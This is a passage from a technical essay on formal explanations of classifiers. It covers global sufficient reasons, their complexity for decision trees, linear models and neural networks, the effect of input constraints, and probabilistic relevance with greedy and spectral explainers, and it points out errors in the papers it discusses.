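The deletion algorithm therefore returns the same set whatever order it tries the features in, and that set is the smallest one, so there is no need to search for a shorter explanation. The set also contains exactly the features that can change some prediction on their own. If we turn one input into another of a different class by changing one feature at a time, the class must change at some step, and the feature changed at that step can by itself change the prediction for the input just before it. So every feature is either necessary for at least one decision or redundant for all of them.

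An example in the paper conflicts with this theorem. To show how hitting sets work, Bassan and colleagues suppose that a classifier's local contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and they give {2, 4} as the smallest global sufficient reason. But {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also contain a feature from each set and are just as small. No classifier on a full feature space can have only these contrastive reasons, because some single features would also have to be contrastive reasons. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, and the example does describe what happens when some inputs are impossible.

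### When the global question is easier than the local one

Bassan and colleagues compare decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks with ReLU units. A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that branches can merge again, and in the version they use, no path tests the same feature twice. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A feature is redundant if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason and necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. The global versions require this for all inputs. Each table cell gives the difficulty of the local question, then the global one.

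| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Are k or fewer features sufficient? | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
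| Is this feature necessary? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |

Linear models are the only ones for which it is harder to find the smallest sufficient set of features for the whole model than for a single decision, though one would expect this of other models too.

A linear model is easy to explain locally because each feature's contribution to a given applicant's score is known. For an approved applicant, a program can calculate how far changing each feature could lower the score, then hold fixed the features with the largest falls until the others together can't bring the score below the threshold. The global question covers all applicants, so the program has to consider every total that the features can produce. Suppose three features are worth 3, 5 and 9 points, a fourth is worth half a point, and the lender approves any total above 12¼. The fourth feature matters, because an applicant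 with 3 + 9 = 12 points needs the extra half. If the threshold were 10¼, the fourth feature would never matter, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 10. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use this problem to prove that the global question is hard.

The result supports the textbook warning that a linear classifier's weights may not explain its behaviour globally. But it requires weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, like the points on a typical credit scorecard, a program can answer the question quickly by listing every reachable total.

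For decision trees the order reverses, and the smallest sufficient set is easier to find globally than locally. Checking one candidate set S is easy in both cases, but an individual decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, and finding the smallest may require searching through them. The whole model has only one minimal set, so the deletion algorithm finds it with one check per feature. Each check compares pairs of leaves. If two leaves have different classes and their paths don't conflict on any feature in S, then S is not sufficient. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than half a million pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

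The paper claims the same result for decision diagrams, but the proof treats each leaf as the end of a single path, as in a tree. In a diagram with merging branches, exponentially many paths can lead to the same leaf. A simple repair may not exist. A feature is globally redundant exactly when the diagrams for "feature = 0" and "feature = 1" compute the same function, and computer scientists have a fast randomised test for this but don't seem to have a deterministic one that runs in polynomial time. It is therefore safest to read the global results for this column as results about trees.

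The same reversal occurs for neural networks, but at a higher level of difficulty. The local question is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because it requires a search through candidate sets, each of which is hard to check. Globally, a short certificate can refute the claim that k features are enough. The certificate consists of k + 1 pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair get different classes but differ in only one feature, which is a different feature for each pair. The first three rows of the deletion table for f are such a certificate for k = 2, so no two features suffice.

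Three of the global questions are coNP-complete for both linear models and networks with hidden layers: checking a set, finding the smallest set and checking for redundancy. The corresponding local questions are all harder for networks with hidden layers than for linear models.

Necessity, by contrast, is harder to check for every decision than for one. For one decision, a program can flip the feature and see whether the prediction changes. To check every decision, it must rule out any input where the flip changes nothing. The proof that this is hard takes a logical formula and builds a network that returns 1 if the formula is true and an extra feature equals 1, and 0 otherwise. The extra feature is globally necessary exactly when the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

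Global necessity is also so strict that it rarely applies. None of the lender's features is globally necessary, since income makes no difference for people without jobs and the guarantor makes no difference for people with jobs. In a linear model, a feature can be globally necessary only if no other feature affects the prediction.

Bassan and colleagues call a model more "globally interpretable" for a given kind of explanation if the global version is strictly easier to compute than the local one. This definition is precise, but it measures computational difficulty, and a person may still find an easily computed explanation useless.

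### Running the check on a network

The paper concludes that the smallest global sufficient reason of a network can be found with a linear number of calls to a verifier. It is a theory paper with no implementation or running times, and later work does not seem to have provided any.

The work each call requires is a bigger constraint than the number of calls. A robustness query varies a single input within a small region. Checking a global sufficient reason means comparing two inputs that share the same values on S but can otherwise lie anywhere in the feature space, so the verifier needs two copies of the network. Properties that compare several runs of a system are called hyperproperties, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) uses them to express global requirements on neural networks.

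In his slide presentation *Formal XAI*, Bassan says that verifiers could handle networks of under 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025, but that they still can't handle state-of-the-art models. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) also reports rapid progress, especially by α,β-CROWN, a verifier that calculates proven bounds on the value of each neuron. Such bounds tend to be tight for small regions and loose for large ones, so progress on small regions may not help much with global checks. A better guide is probably the limit of a few tens of ReLU units that Huang and Marques-Silva gave for explanations over the whole feature space, and a global check doubles the number of units. In the same slides, Bassan treats the need for a linear number of NP-hard queries as a serious obstacle even for local explanations.

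An analyst can avoid many of the verifier calls by testing first. If two inputs differ in only one feature and get different classes, that feature must belong in the set. Running the network on ordinary data while changing one feature at a time should find such pairs for most features that matter. One verifier call can then check whether the features found so far are sufficient. If they are not, the verifier returns two inputs that agree on all of those features but get different classes. Changing the first input into the second one feature at a time reveals a feature that the analyst missed. Repeating this check until the set is sufficient takes at most one more call than the number of features that testing missed. The last call is likely to be the slowest, because it has to prove that no further pair exists.

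### What the set leaves out

The global sufficient reason meets the demands for a definition, a link to local explanations and a proof better than any merged or averaged explanation does. Its definition is exact, a theorem relates it to local reasons, and a solver can prove it over the whole feature space. But a reader learns very little about f from it. The competing classifier g has the same global sufficient reason, {x1, x2, x3}, and so does a classifier that reverses all of f's decisions. Of the 256 possible yes/no classifiers of three features, 218 depend on all three, and they all share this explanation.

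The set of features that settles every prediction also doesn't show how often each feature matters. In the MNIST experiment with a patch of 20 pixels, the network predicted "six" for only one of the 1,048,576 ways to colour the patch. Flipping a given pixel changes the prediction for just two of these colourings, but all 20 pixels belong to the set. The set would be the same if flipping each pixel changed the prediction for half of the colourings.

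For a trained network, the set may contain every feature. Training rarely reduces a feature's influence to exactly zero, and with continuous inputs even a tiny influence can change the predicted class of an input close enough to the decision boundary. "All 30 features matter" would then be a proven but uninformative global explanation. One remedy is a probabilistic definition, under which the features have to settle only most predictions.

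When the set is short, though, it can lead to a complete description of the classifier. If only 10 of 200 yes/no features ever matter, an analyst can fix the other 190 at any values and run the classifier on all 1,024 combinations of the remaining ten. The results give the classifier's exact decision for every possible input. For f, this produces the eight-row truth table.

Restricting the question to a group can also make the answer more informative. Among people with permanent jobs, the global sufficient reason is {x2} for f and {x3} for g. Among people without jobs, it is {x3} for f and {x2} for g. Giving a reason for each group therefore distinguishes the classifiers, while giving a single reason for everybody does not.

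The features outside the set may be as interesting as those inside it. The lender can stop asking whether people apply online, because the answer never affects a decision. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), by Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, defines a classifier as biased if it can make decisions based on protected features such as gender. As Bassan and colleagues point out, a classifier is unbiased in this sense exactly when all its protected features are globally redundant. Proving this would guarantee that no applicant could get a different decision by changing only their gender. The proof would not rule out indirect discrimination, because another feature, such as a job title, may reveal much of the same information.

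### When some inputs are impossible

The proof that only one minimal set exists combines the values of two applicants to construct a third, so it works only if the third applicant is possible. Suppose the lender gives a guarantor to everyone with a high income and to nobody else, so that x2 and x3 are always equal. Only eight of the sixteen inputs can then occur. On these inputs f returns the shared value of x2 and x3, so {x2} and {x3} are both global sufficient reasons. Their intersection is the empty set, which would be sufficient only if the lender made the same decision for everyone.

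The related results also fail. The deletion algorithm returns {x3} if it tries to remove x2 first and {x2} if it tries x3 first. Neither feature is necessary for any decision, because one can't change without the other, but both appear in minimal reasons, so neither is redundant. The hitting-set relation still holds, because the only minimal contrastive reason is now {x2, x3}, and either feature alone hits it.

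Bassan and colleagues write that the proofs of duality and uniqueness don't depend on any assumptions about the input domain. That is true if it means features can have many or continuous values, but uniqueness still requires every combination of those values to be possible.

Such combinations are often impossible only because of how categories are encoded. Many programs turn a category into a group of yes/no features, exactly one of which is 1. If a classifier approves applications only in January and the month is encoded as twelve such features, the January feature is sufficient by itself. The other eleven are also sufficient together, because they are all 0 only in January. Both sets are subset-minimal, and a deletion algorithm that starts by removing January returns eleven features when one would be enough. Treating the month as a single feature with twelve values removes the problem.

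### Reducts, the same idea for tables of data

Rough-set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak founded in the early 1980s, has a closely related notion called a reduct. In a table, each row describes a case and the last column gives a decision. A reduct is a subset-minimal set of the other columns that still separates any two rows with different decisions. If the decisions come from a classifier, a reduct is exactly a subset-minimal global sufficient reason over the table's rows instead of the whole feature space.

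A table can have many reducts, and the core is the set of columns that all of them share. If x2 and x3 agree in every row, {x2} and {x3} are both reducts of the table for f and the core is empty. If the table contains every possible input, there is only one reduct, which is also the core. The uniqueness theorem therefore rarely applies to real tables, because they contain only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

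Losing uniqueness also makes the smallest set harder to find. Any collection of sets of features can be turned into an example. The only possible inputs are one in which every feature is 0 and, for each set in the collection, one with 1 for the features in that set and 0 elsewhere. The classifier approves any input that contains at least one 1. A set of features then separates the refused input from all the approved ones exactly when it includes at least one feature from every set in the collection. The collection {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} gives four possible inputs and four global sufficient reasons tied for smallest, as in the illustration that conflicts with the theorem.

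Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. So when only some inputs are possible, finding the smallest global sufficient reason can be NP-hard even for a classifier as simple as "approve if any feature is 1", which a small decision tree can represent. The result that trees are easier to explain globally than locally therefore depends on every combination of feature values being possible. For networks, the short certificate also stops working, because it consists of pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature, and such pairs may not exist.

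### How constraints change the reasons for single decisions

Most research on impossible inputs concerns local explanations. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on every input that breaks a known constraint. A sufficient reason then only has to guarantee the decision for possible inputs, so two classifiers that differ only on impossible inputs get the same explanations. If income and guarantor always agree, f and g therefore get the same explanations, because they disagree only on inputs where income and guarantor differ.

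Existing solvers can handle this definition without modification. If κ is the constraint and φ is the formula for approval, the reasons for an approval are those of the formula κ → φ, which counts every impossible input as approved. Gorji and Rubin show that the seemingly more natural choice, counting impossible inputs as refused, produces the longest reasons, because each reason must then also rule out the impossible inputs. For the lender's applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), κ → φ correctly gives {x2} and {x3}, while counting impossible inputs as refused gives {x2, x3}.

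Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains one that is valid under the constraint and is never longer, and sometimes shorter. They tested this on the records of 6,945 patients with head injuries, using about three quarters of the records to train a decision tree. For one patient, the path through the tree had five conditions and the ordinary sufficient reason had four, including "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". Since everyone belongs to exactly one age group, "in age group 1" could replace both, which left three conditions. But the shorter reason covers fewer patients, because it excludes age groups 2 to 5. Gorji and Rubin keep both reasons, because the choice depends on whether the reader prefers a short explanation or a general one.

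Constraints can also increase the number of reasons. For one finished game of noughts and crosses in which X has filled the top row, a decision tree's prediction of a win for X has 8 sufficient reasons without constraints. It has 11 if no square can contain both symbols, and 46 if the players must also take turns. One of the 46 consists only of three empty squares and an O in a corner. Given those four squares, O could not have won and the board could not be full, so X must have won. The reason is correct, but it leaves out the row that X completed. It explains the result through the rules of the game, and reveals little about how the tree reached its prediction.

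Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, regard such extra reasons as a defect. In one of their examples, the classifier reads only one feature, which is 1 exactly when enough of the other features are 1. If there are 30 other features and at least 15 must be 1, an input of all 1s has one obvious reason and 155,117,520 others. Each of the others is valid and minimal, although it contains no feature that the classifier reads.

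They solve this by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. They discard a reason if another valid one covers everything it covers and more. In the example, only the reason that names the last feature remains. This makes explanations more general but takes more computation. Checking whether a set of feature values is sufficient is coNP-complete, while checking that no other reason has strictly greater coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

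If two reasons cover exactly the same inputs, Cooper and Amgoud's method keeps only one of them. When income and guarantor always agree, "high income" and "has a guarantor" are equivalent, and the method can keep either. No method restricted to possible inputs could determine which feature f uses, because f makes the same decisions on those inputs either way. To find out, an auditor has to run the lender's program on impossible applicants, such as one with a high income and no guarantor.

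Cooper and Amgoud also consider using only the inputs in a dataset, which makes the computation easy. For m records and n features, the time needed to find a minimal reason grows in proportion to m × n², and the classifier can remain a black box. But the explanations of different inputs can contradict each other. They give the example of a classifier that recognises mammals. In a dataset without a platypus, "it milks its young" explains why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so one of the explanations must be wrong. Reasons computed over all possible inputs can't conflict in this way.

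The guarantee also depends on the constraint being true. By definition, nobody belongs to two age groups, but income and guarantor may agree in a lender's records only because of a policy that could change next year. A proof that assumes they agree would not cover an applicant for whom they don't.

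## Global explanations that hold with a stated probability

The set of features that determines every prediction of a trained network may include all the features, so researchers have relaxed the requirement and ask only that the set determine most predictions. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, justify this by citing psychological research that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once.

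### Local and global relevance

Let S be a set of features, v an input, and D a probability distribution over inputs. The local relevance of S at v is

Pr[f(z) = f(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S],

where z is a random input from D. In words, it is the probability that an input gets the same class as v, given that it has v's values on S. The global relevance R(S) is the average of the local relevance over all inputs v, weighted by how likely D makes them. It equals the probability that two random inputs that agree on S get the same class. If every input has a positive probability, a local relevance of 1 makes S a sufficient reason for v, and a global relevance of 1 makes it a global sufficient reason.

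The lender's classifier f approves the applicant (1, 1, 0, 1), who has a permanent job, a high income and no guarantor, and applies online. The values below assume that all sixteen inputs are equally likely. Adding x4 to any of these sets does not change its value.

| Features in S | Local relevance at (1, 1, 0, 1) | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 (job) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 (income) | 0.75 | 0.625 |
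| x3 (guarantor) | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x1, x3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x2, x3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 |

Adding x3 to {x2} lowers the local relevance from 0.75 to 0.5, because the classifier approves three quarters of the people with a high income but only half of those who also lack a guarantor. The global relevance still rises from 0.625 to 0.75, because the increases in local relevance for other applicants outweigh the decrease for this one. Among people with a high income, local relevance rises from 0.75 to 1 for those with a guarantor, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for those with neither a job nor a guarantor, whom f refuses.

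A global relevance is hard to interpret without a baseline. The empty set already scores 0.5 for f, and it scores higher for a classifier that favours one class. If a lender refuses 95% of applicants, two random applicants get the same decision with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so an explanation that names no features would pass a threshold of 0.9.

Relevance also understates how well a reader could predict decisions from S. The surrogate h, "approve exactly when income is high", agrees with f on 75% of inputs, but {x2} has a relevance of only 0.625, because relevance compares two random applicants and either may be an exception to the rule. Suppose there are two classes and a reader always guesses the more common decision for each combination of values on S. The reader's error rate is then between (1 − R(S))/2 and 1 − R(S). The reader guesses wrong on every input where S has a local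 relevance below one half, so such inputs make up at most 1 − R(S) of the total. This links the global explanation to single decisions exactly, if weakly. With a global relevance of 0.95, for example, S can have a local relevance below one half for at most 5% of inputs.

### Why the average never falls

Take any group of inputs of which f approves a share p. Two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². One more feature splits the group into two parts, which contain shares w and 1 − w of the members and have approval rates p₁ and p₀. The probability of agreement then rises by

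2w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₀)²,

which can't be negative. For people with a high income, the guarantor feature splits the group in half, with approval rates of 1 and 0.5, so the rise is 2 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.125.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that global relevance is monotone, meaning it never falls when S grows. Their proof covers continuous features, features that depend on each other, and any number of classes. Local relevance isn't monotone even for tiny classifiers, as the table shows.

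Unlike the exact definition, the relaxed one can give several minimal explanations for the same model. At a threshold of 0.7, each of the three pairs from x1, x2 and x3 is a subset-minimal explanation of f. For the lender who requires any 16 of 31 conditions, all sets of the same size have the same relevance, so a suitable threshold makes every set of 16 conditions minimal. That gives 300,540,195 global explanations, whereas the exact definition gives one, containing all 31 conditions.

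### Deleting features from the full set

Monotonicity is enough to guarantee that the deletion algorithm returns a subset-minimal set of features. The version by Bassan, Huang and Katz starts with all features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers relevance least, as long as relevance stays at or above the threshold. Once it can't drop any single feature, it can't drop any group of features either, because removing more features never raises relevance.

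The loop as printed has an error. It continues only while every remaining feature could be removed, but it should continue as long as at least one could be. At a threshold of 0.8, the printed version stops immediately and returns all four of f's features, because removing x1, x2 or x3 would lower relevance to 0.75. The corrected version removes x4 and returns the other three.

For a single decision, even the corrected loop can stop too early. Suppose two features have ten equally likely values each. A classifier approves the input (1, 1), rejects the 18 inputs that share exactly one value with it, and approves the other 81. For the approval of (1, 1), each feature alone has a local relevance of 0.1, while the empty set has 0.82. At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm can't drop just one feature, so it returns both, even though dropping both would meet the threshold.

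The running time depends on how quickly a program can compute relevance. For a decision tree with independent features, the program goes through every pair of leaves with the same class and sums the probabilities that two inputs agreeing on S reach them. For other models, Bassan, Huang and Katz replace D with a fixed dataset. The program runs the model once on each record, then compares the records that agree on S. With 1,000 records there are about half a million pairs, regardless of the model's size. The method uses no solver, so it would work for the largest networks.

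Finding a subset-minimal global explanation therefore takes polynomial time in both settings. Finding a subset-minimal explanation of one prediction is NP-hard for a decision tree, even if all inputs are equally likely. Under the exact definitions, the global problem is also easier than the local one for decision trees when the task is to find the smallest sufficient set.

For neural networks and tree ensembles, Bassan, Huang and Katz prove a similar contrast over a fixed dataset, but their local and global results don't seem to count the same inputs. They prove the local problem hard using a dataset of one record. If local relevance counted only records that agree with the input on S, there would be almost nothing to compute. The proof instead appears to give the free features that record's values, which creates exponentially many mixed inputs outside the dataset, enough to encode a hard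 logical problem. The fast global method evaluates the model only on the records themselves. Part of the difference in difficulty may therefore come from this mismatch.

### What a fixed dataset can prove

Restricting the claim to a dataset makes it easy to prove but weak. Suppose every record contains a unique application number. Each record can then be compared only with itself, so the number alone has a relevance of 1. A deletion run could return the number as the complete explanation, even though the classifier ignores it. An exact income, or a combination of ten ordinary features, can identify records almost as well.

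Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers a negligible fraction of a large feature space, so an explanation fitted to it can miss the classifier's logic.

An analyst who can run the classifier on new inputs can test it beyond the dataset. If the features are independent, the analyst can draw a random applicant, redraw every feature outside S, and check whether the decision changes. Repeating this 10,000 times estimates R(S) to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof, but it takes little computation even for a model that no verifier could handle. Finding a good set is harder than checking one. Bassan, Huang and Katz leave open how to guarantee that the set is minimal when the program only estimates relevance.

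### Features that are worth more together

A subset-minimal set may still be larger than necessary. Knowing how a feature's value depends on what else is in the set helps in finding the smallest one. Under f, x1 adds nothing to the relevance of the empty set, 0.125 to that of {x2}, and 0.25 to that of {x2, x3}. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that if the features are independent, adding a feature to a set raises relevance by at least as much as adding it to any subset of that set. This property is called supermodularity, and its opposite, diminishing returns, is called submodularity.

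The proof requires the features to be independent. In the counterexample, the classifier outputs x1, and x2 equals x1 in 70% of cases. On its own, x2 raises relevance from 0.52 to 0.6, but it adds nothing once x1 is in the set. The example also shows that when features are dependent, a feature can gain relevance even if the classifier doesn't use it.

For contrastive explanations, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the decision changes when one redraws the features in S and keeps the rest. It equals 1 − R(the features outside S), so it is submodular under independence. For f, it is 0.25 for x1, x2 or x3 alone, 0.5 for {x2, x3}, and 0.375 for the other two pairs. With two classes it can't exceed 0.5, because redrawing every feature produces another random applicant. A threshold of 1 recovers the exact definition of sufficient reasons. The paper says it also does so for contrastive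 explanations, but no contrastive set can reach that threshold, and the exact definition requires only that some change alters the decision.

### Building a set from nothing

The second algorithm in *Unifying Formal Explanations* starts from the empty set and keeps adding the feature that raises the value most, until the value reaches the threshold. The printed loop stops one feature short. For f at a threshold of 0.7, it would return {x2} or {x3}, with a relevance of 0.625. The obvious correction is to add the last feature before stopping.

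For contrastive sets, a classic result guarantees that this greedy method finds a set larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor of order ln(V/m), where V is the value of the full set and m is the smallest value of any single feature. Over a dataset with independent features, the factor is at most of order ln |D|, where |D| is the number of records. For f at a threshold of 0.5, the smallest set is {x2, x3}, but the greedy method may start with x1, which ties for first place, and end up with all three features.

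For sufficient sets, supermodularity works against the greedy method. A feature that looks worthless at the start may be essential later, and the method has no way of knowing this. Bassan, Huang and Katz give a factor of order 1/(1 − κ) + ln(V/m), with

κ = 1 − minᵢ (what i adds to all the other features) / (what i adds to the empty set).

This formula appears to be inverted. *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (2013), by Iyer and Bilmes, uses the same formula for submodular functions, where the last gain is never larger than the first, so κ lies between 0 and 1. For a supermodular function, the last gain is never smaller than the first, so κ is zero or negative and 1/(1 − κ) is at most 1. The bound also shrinks as the features interact more. It is supposed to come from a 2021 paper by Shi, Yang and Wang on covering problems without submodularity.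 They measure how far a function is from being submodular, and a larger departure should weaken the guarantee. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) inverts the ratio to define curvature for supermodular functions, which makes the bound change in the expected direction.

Parity makes a good test because no single feature helps. Suppose a lender records 200 independent yes/no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and approves an application if and only if exactly one of two particular facts is true. Every single feature has a relevance of 0.5, the same as the empty set, while the right pair has a relevance of 1. The greedy method therefore has no basis for choosing a feature until it happens to pick one of the pair, which takes 67 picks on average if it breaks ties at random. It adds the other fact next, because that raises relevance to 1, and ends up with 68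 features on average, 34 times the optimum. With 2,000 facts, the ratio is about ten times higher.

The printed formula divides by zero here. If we treat the ratio as infinite, the curvature term vanishes and leaves ln 2, or about 0.69, which would guarantee a constant factor that the greedy method clearly doesn't achieve. If we invert the ratio, the term becomes infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. It guarantees nothing for f either, because x1 adds zero to the empty set but 0.25 to the full set.

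The theorem as stated also assumes a fixed dataset with independent features, which is very restrictive. For features to be exactly independent, every combination of their observed values must appear in the data. A dataset of 1,000 records can then have at most nine features that vary, because ten would need at least 1,024 records. Once the constant features are removed, any method comes within a factor of nine. A constant bound therefore does exist for a fixed dataset, but it has little to do with the greedy method.

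Choosing sets more cleverly wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) considers choosing at most k elements to maximise a function that never decreases as elements are added. If an element's gain can vary between 1 − c and 1, no method that evaluates the function on a polynomial number of sets can guarantee more than a share 1 − c of the maximum. That share falls to zero as c approaches 1. But the result concerns such functions in general, so a method that exploits the special structure of relevance can do better.

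### Relevance as a sum of squares

Koriche and Bounia use that structure. They fix k and look for the most relevant set of at most k features. They assume that the features are independent and that every combination of values has a positive probability, so their claim covers the whole feature space.

With +1 for yes and −1 for no, the lender's classifier is f = ½(x2 + x3 + x1x2 − x1x3). Every classifier with yes/no features can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products like these, its Fourier expansion. If all inputs are equally likely, the energy W(S) is the sum of the squared weights of all products that use only features in S, including the constant term if there is one. Koriche and Bounia prove that

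R(S) = (1 + W(S)) / 2.

The proof uses two inputs, x and z, that agree on S. The product f(x)f(z) is 1 when their classes match and −1 when they don't, so R(S) is half the sum of 1 and the average of f(x)f(z). Averaging over the features outside S cancels every product of features that includes any of them, so the average of f(x)f(z) is the sum of the squared weights of the remaining products.

For f, each of the four weights has a square of ¼. The set {x2} contains one product, which gives (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625. The set {x1, x2} contains x2 and x1x2, which gives 0.75. Global relevance is supermodular because a feature added to a larger set can complete more products. The formula is limited because squaring removes the signs of the weights. The competing classifier g has the same weights as f apart from two signs, so every set of features has the same global relevance under f and g.

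Koriche and Bounia construct replacements for the products so that the formula still holds for features with more than two values or with unequal probabilities.

### The spectral explainer

Their algorithm, the spectral explainer, must first find the large weights without listing every weight, since d yes/no features have 2ᵈ possible products. It extends a 1993 method by Kushilevitz and Mansour. The algorithm goes through the features in order and branches on whether the product includes each one. At every branch, it estimates the combined energy of all the products that remain possible by running the classifier on pairs of inputs that share their values on the features it hasn't reached yet and have independent values on the rest. It drops a branch if the energy is too low. The total energy of a classifier is 1, so the algorithm can keep only a limited number of branches at each level.

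The second step discards features that contribute little energy through products of at most k features. The last step tries every set of at most k remaining features and returns the one with the most energy.

Koriche and Bounia prove that, with a confidence the user chooses, the relevance of the result is within ε of the best possible for that size. The running time is polynomial in the number of features d and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can have, so it grows polynomially with d when c, k and ε are fixed. The smallest explanation of a single decision is much harder to find. Koriche and Bounia cite results that even approximating it to within almost a factor of d is NP-hard for both neural networks and decision trees.

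The method still requires a lot of computation. In the implemented version, the number of classifier runs grows roughly in proportion to d × c²ᵏ/ε⁴. With yes/no features, increasing k by one multiplies the number of runs by about four, and halving ε multiplies it by about sixteen. For 20 yes/no features, k = 5, ε = 0.35 and 90% confidence, the theorem requires about 3.5 trillion runs.

### Tests on parity

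In their experiments, Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of the samples the theorem requires. They chose this number by reducing the sample size on hidden parities until the method began to fail, then keeping a safety margin of about a factor of three. They compared the spectral explainer with greedy selection from the empty set, on artificial classifiers and on networks trained on real data.

| Artificial classifier | Spectral explainer | Greedy selection |
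|---|---|---|
| Hidden parity | best set in all 130 runs | best set in 7 of 120 runs with two or more hidden features |
| Hidden parity of three features with 5% of labels flipped | no failures in 600 runs | succeeded in 2% of these runs |
| "Synergy Trap" | best set in all 40 runs | relevance stuck at 0.75 in 28 of 30 runs with k ≥ 3 |

The Synergy Trap approves everyone who has one particular feature and applies a parity rule to everyone else. Greedy selection picks that feature, then stops because adding any other one shows no benefit. The results on plain hidden parity are slightly less impressive than they look because the researchers calibrated the sample size on the same kind of classifier.

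These tests omit a stronger competitor, greedy deletion from the full set of features. In a hidden parity, redrawing one feature changes the decision half the time if the parity uses that feature and never otherwise, so a deletion program can quickly identify the irrelevant features. It would also solve the Synergy Trap. Greedy methods fail on parity when they build up from the empty set, but this doesn't apply to greedy methods in general.

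Deletion can still miss the smallest set. Suppose a lender looks only at income for people with permanent jobs, and approves everyone else when exactly one of two further conditions holds. If all inputs are equally likely, job and income together have a relevance of 0.75. With the threshold set at 0.75, deletion may drop income first, because removing any one of the four features lowers relevance equally. The job and the two conditions also have a relevance of 0.75, but removing any of them would take it below the threshold, so deletion returns three features instead of two.

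### Tests on trained networks

For the real datasets, Koriche and Bounia reduced every feature to a yes/no test and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. They ran each method six times for each k from 1 to 5, or 30 runs per dataset.

| Dataset | Features | Best set found, spectral | Best set found, greedy | Highest relevance with five features | Minutes per spectral run, k = 5 |
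|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 30 | 30 | 0.925 | 4 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 8 | 30 | 25 | 0.920 | 4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 9 | 30 | 21 | 0.751 | 7 |
| Heart Disease | 11 | 30 | 28 | 0.824 | 12 |
| Adult | 11 | 30 | 30 | 0.924 | 10 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 30 | 26 | 0.890 | 16 |
| Bank Marketing | 16 | 18 | 13 | 0.953 | 14 |
| Mushroom | 20 | 24 | 17 | 0.817 | 33 |
| Credit-G | 20 | 24 | 21 | 0.783 | 41 |

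The spectral explainer found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and greedy selection did so in 211. The spectral explainer gave the same answer in all six runs of every setting (a combination of dataset and k), so its 24 misses come from four settings. It was more stable than greedy selection, which was consistent in 24 of the 45 settings. But its advantage in relevance is small. The largest reported shortfall from the optimum was 0.004 for the spectral explainer and 0.018 for greedy selection, which finished in a fraction of a second.

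The guarantee hardly constrains these results. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, and with two classes every set has a relevance of at least 0.5. On Tic-Tac-Toe, where the best five features reach 0.751, even the empty set is within 0.35 of the optimum. The same is true of Heart Disease, Mushroom and Credit-G. The method did find the best sets, which is better evidence that it works than its formal success rate.

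For a classifier with 20 yes/no features, it would be simpler and much faster to evaluate every possible input once and compute the exact relevance of each of the 15,504 sets of five features. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs, whereas the spectral method at k = 5 runs the classifier about 35 billion times, even with the reduced sample size. Koriche and Bounia used brute force to compute the optimum when scoring the two methods. At k = 5, the spectral method needs fewer runs than there are possible inputs only when the classifier has about 36 features or more.

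The explainer found hidden parities of three features among 128, where enumeration is impossible, in under four minutes. But trained networks seem harder at that scale. Koriche and Bounia report that with around 60 features, a run takes several hours and the energy is spread so thinly that no feature survives pruning. The guarantee then holds trivially, because no explanation could improve on the empty set by as much as ε.

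### Groups and combinations behind the average

A single number doesn't show where an explanation fails. For f, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} both have a relevance of 0.75. The first determines every decision about people with jobs but doesn't help predict the rest. The second determines every decision where income and guarantor have the same value, and none where they differ. Failing on a small group barely lowers the relevance. If S determines the decisions for 99% of applicants and leaves the remaining 1% with an even chance of approval, its relevance is 0.995.

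An analyst can largely fix this by reporting the approval rate for each combination of values. Three yes/no features have only eight combinations, so the table is short. It also shows the direction of each effect, which a list of features doesn't. The set {x1, x2} has the same global relevance for f and g, but the tables differ. Under f, everyone with a job and a high income gets approved, while under g, half of them do.

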